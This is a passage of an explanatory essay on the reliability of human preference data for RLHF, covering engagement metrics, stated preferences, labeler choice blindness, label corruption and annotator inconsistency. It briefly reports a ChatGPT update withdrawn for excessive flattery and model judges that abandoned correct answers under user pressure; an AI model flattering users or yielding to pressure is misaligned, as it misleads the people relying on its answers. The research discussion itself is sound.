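An engineer who counts videos would rate the two middle feeds equally, though one leaves the user worse off than the original feed and the other leaves the user much better off. With the last feed, a user who thinks about it will delete the app, and the count will fall from 5 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues found both results in their more general model, where a user's engagement can rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

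Decent evidence supports the third step. In an experiment that Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published in 2022, people who could set limits on their own future screen time used their phones substantially less. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of social media use. That is a large share, but more than two thirds of use had other causes, so engagement is still some evidence of what people want.

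The first step is the easiest to dispute, because a company can also see who deletes its app and can ask people what they think of it. The conclusion also assumes that what people prefer on reflection should take priority over what they choose in the moment, a value judgment that Bernheim and Rangel declined to make. That judgment seems safe for people who set themselves limits, since they have chosen to restrict their own choices, but less safe for people who have never tried to cut down.

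OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had helped weaken another signal that kept flattery in check. These users were rating their own conversations, so they had more at stake than hired labelers do.

### Norms instead of preferences

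Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that satisfying people's preferences can't be the whole aim. In their view, preferences don't fully capture what people value, because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, and people sometimes can't rank two options because the values at stake have no common measure. They also argue that a rational person need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that those axioms don't separate acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones anyway. They think AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

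The claim about common measures is partly testable. Suppose a user wants a letter to a dying friend, and readers split evenly between two drafts, one frank about an old quarrel and the other comforting. An editor then fixes a clumsy sentence in the comforting draft, and 88 percent of readers prefer the corrected version to the original. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 88 percent should also prefer the corrected version to the frank draft. If readers still split almost evenly between those two, a single scale with independent noise doesn't describe their choices.

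However, Thurstone's law can also produce such a result, so it would not prove that frankness and comfort have no common measure. If the hidden reasons for liking one comforting draft apply equally to the other, a small improvement to one clearly affects the choice between them but has little effect on the choice between it and the frank draft. The evidence would then favour a richer formula over giving up on utility.

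Another difficulty with the positive proposal is that people have to judge norms too. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that many people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They also suggest that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which they treat as equivalent, may win different levels of support. They offer no data on this, but the worry is reasonable.

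Developers' methods are also closer to the proposal than you might expect from its name, though they mostly lack the negotiation it calls for. The labelers for OpenAI's summaries learned to apply the researchers' standard, and in constitutional AI, people specify principles for a model's behaviour.

### Answers with nothing at stake

A label is not a revealed preference in Samuelson's sense, although people in this debate often treat labels as the kind of choices economists study. Samuelson's shopper pays for a basket of goods and takes it home, whereas a labeler who picks one poem over another earns the same either way and may never use the resulting chatbot. Labelers also often answer a question other than which response they prefer, such as which would be more helpful to somebody else. Economists would call these labels stated preferences, and they have argued over the value of stated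 preferences for more than eighty years.

In 1931 Thurstone asked someone to choose between imaginary combinations of hats, shoes and overcoats, and used the answers to draw curves of the person's tastes. In 1942 the economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman dismissed such data as worthless, arguing that people can't know how they would react to a situation they aren't in.

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, large sums of money depended on whether surveys could measure what people value. Many Americans cared about that coast but never planned to visit, so their purchases couldn't show how much it was worth to them. Richard Carson and colleagues surveyed the public and put the loss at $2.8 billion or more. Critics, some funded by Exxon, replied that survey answers hardly change with the amount of harm at stake. In one study, people offered an average of $80 to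 save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A government panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow decided in 1993 that careful surveys could still be a starting point for assessing damages. Economists never fully agreed. The title of a 2012 paper by Jerry Hausman described the method's path as "from dubious to hopeless", while Carson was still defending it as practical where no prices exist.

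One result from this literature is encouraging for RLHF. In 2004, Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder had some people choose between beef steaks for real money and others choose hypothetically. The hypothetical group chose to buy a steak more often, but both groups would generally pay about the same extra amount for a better one. RLHF mostly asks people to make this kind of comparison, by judging which of two answers is better.

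Giving labelers a stake is difficult. If a developer pays them for agreeing with one another, they gain by guessing the common answer instead of reporting their own. If the developer relies on users, who are affected by the model's answers, they may give high ratings to whatever feels good in the moment, as OpenAI found.

### Swapped choices

Whether a label means anything also depends on whether the labeler had a definite view. Wu tested this by looking for choice blindness among data labelers. Fifty people recruited online did what looked like an ordinary labeling job. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers from an Anthropic dataset and picked the better answer in each. For half of the pairs, participants then saw their chosen answer alone on the next page and had to give a reason. For four of these ten, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labelled as their choice.

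Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked an answer connecting the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

People probably noticed some of the 182 swaps counted as unnoticed. In 69 cases, the reason they gave matched their original answer, which suggests some memory of the choice. In 42, the reason matched the swapped answer, as in the example, and in the other 71 it was too vague to match either. Nine people did not object during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The job was open only to workers with high approval ratings, who may have seen little to gain from complaining about an apparent fault in the website.

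A more serious limit is that Wu swapped the choices after participants had made them. In ordinary labeling, the developer would have stored the original choices. The experiment shows that people will often defend a judgment they didn't make, so they may not hold their original judgments very firmly. It doesn't show that 91 percent of labels are wrong, or even how many people would choose differently if they saw the same pair again.

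AI judges did no better in a related test. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers, then calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. When a user instead reported the choice correctly but pressed them to reconsider it, the median model gave in 91 percent of the time. These models are now at least a generation old, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that replacing people with models brought its own problems.

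### How much corruption a reward model absorbs

Wu also trained reward models on the Anthropic data after randomly reversing some of the labels. The table compares the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, to the same kind of model trained on the original labels.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs on which the model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
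| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy did. The gap halved when 16 percent of the labels were wrong, though for a model with 2 billion parameters it took 33 percent. Wu takes this as a sign that the usual accuracy test misses serious damage.

The Bradley-Terry formula suggests a milder reading. If a developer reverses a share s of the labels at random, the chance that the data shows A beating B becomes

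s + (1 - 2 × s) × P(A over B).

Suppose the true gap is 2, so that A should win 88 percent of the time. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins 73 percent of the time and the fitted gap falls to about 1, which still puts A ahead. Given enough data, this kind of noise shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order, as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. Accuracy should therefore hold up better than the gap. At 50 percent, the labels are random and no model could learn from them. The changed verdicts are more worrying, though two models trained on the same clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

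Errors did more harm when they were concentrated on close pairs. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it largely intact. People are probably least reliable on close pairs, so reversing those labels is a more realistic test than adding random noise. It is still a worst case, because Wu reversed every pair in the closest 30 percent, while a labeler with no view would get about half of them right by chance.

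The results come from one dataset, which was already noisy, and from reward models much smaller than the ones companies use. Wu also had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 answers and used the uncorrupted model to judge the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved as the number of answers grew. With 50 percent reversed, the picks were no better than random, although the corrupted models' own scores kept rising. Wu did not train a chatbot with these models. The best evidence that developers can miss bad labels may be a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that Wu mentions. The bug affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of the examples, and nobody found it until months after the release.

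### Asking the same person again

Wu left the obvious next test, asking people the same question twice, to future work. Ghafouri and colleagues searched an existing dataset, PRISM, for pairs of nearly identical prompts that one person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found 136. But in many of these pairs the person had scored two different answers, which they could reasonably like to different degrees. Someone had given different scores to the same answer from the same chatbot in only 44 cases.

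The researchers sorted these 44 by hand and judged that in 25 cases the person had no real attitude to report. For example, one person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four looked like carelessness and one like a real but unsettled opinion. The cases show that such reversals happen, but the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how often.

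*PluriHarms* (Li and colleagues, 2026), the other dataset, contains 100 Americans' ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of these prompts to be the same request in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person rated a request to sabotage a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

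To test whether inconsistency affects which prompts are judged harmful, the researchers compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied in random batches of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five people and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. In their main result, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

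That figure may overstate the effect of the filter, which removes half of the annotators rather than a few bad ones. The paper's appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the consistent half voted, and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11 percent and all 28 would be almost 19 percent. If the headline figure adds the two together, leaving out the inconsistent half flips only about one verdict in nine. A comparison with removing a random half would have helped, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts on which people disagree, and small changes can change the result of a close vote.

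The measure may also count careful reading as inconsistency. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm looks consistent, while someone who gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a question about helping a friend looks inconsistent and has a lower average. This could account for part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A single researcher decided which prompts in PluriHarms were equivalent, and there were only seven pairs, including those where one prompt was meant to be worse. The PluriHarms ratings are of prompts, not chatbot answers. Nobody has yet shown that filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model. They also acknowledge that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, about which people probably do have stable preferences. Their criticism applies mainly to contested judgments,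 such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

Developers could check at little cost whether their own annotators label consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator some items again, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a 10,000-item job would add $250 to a $5,000 bill.
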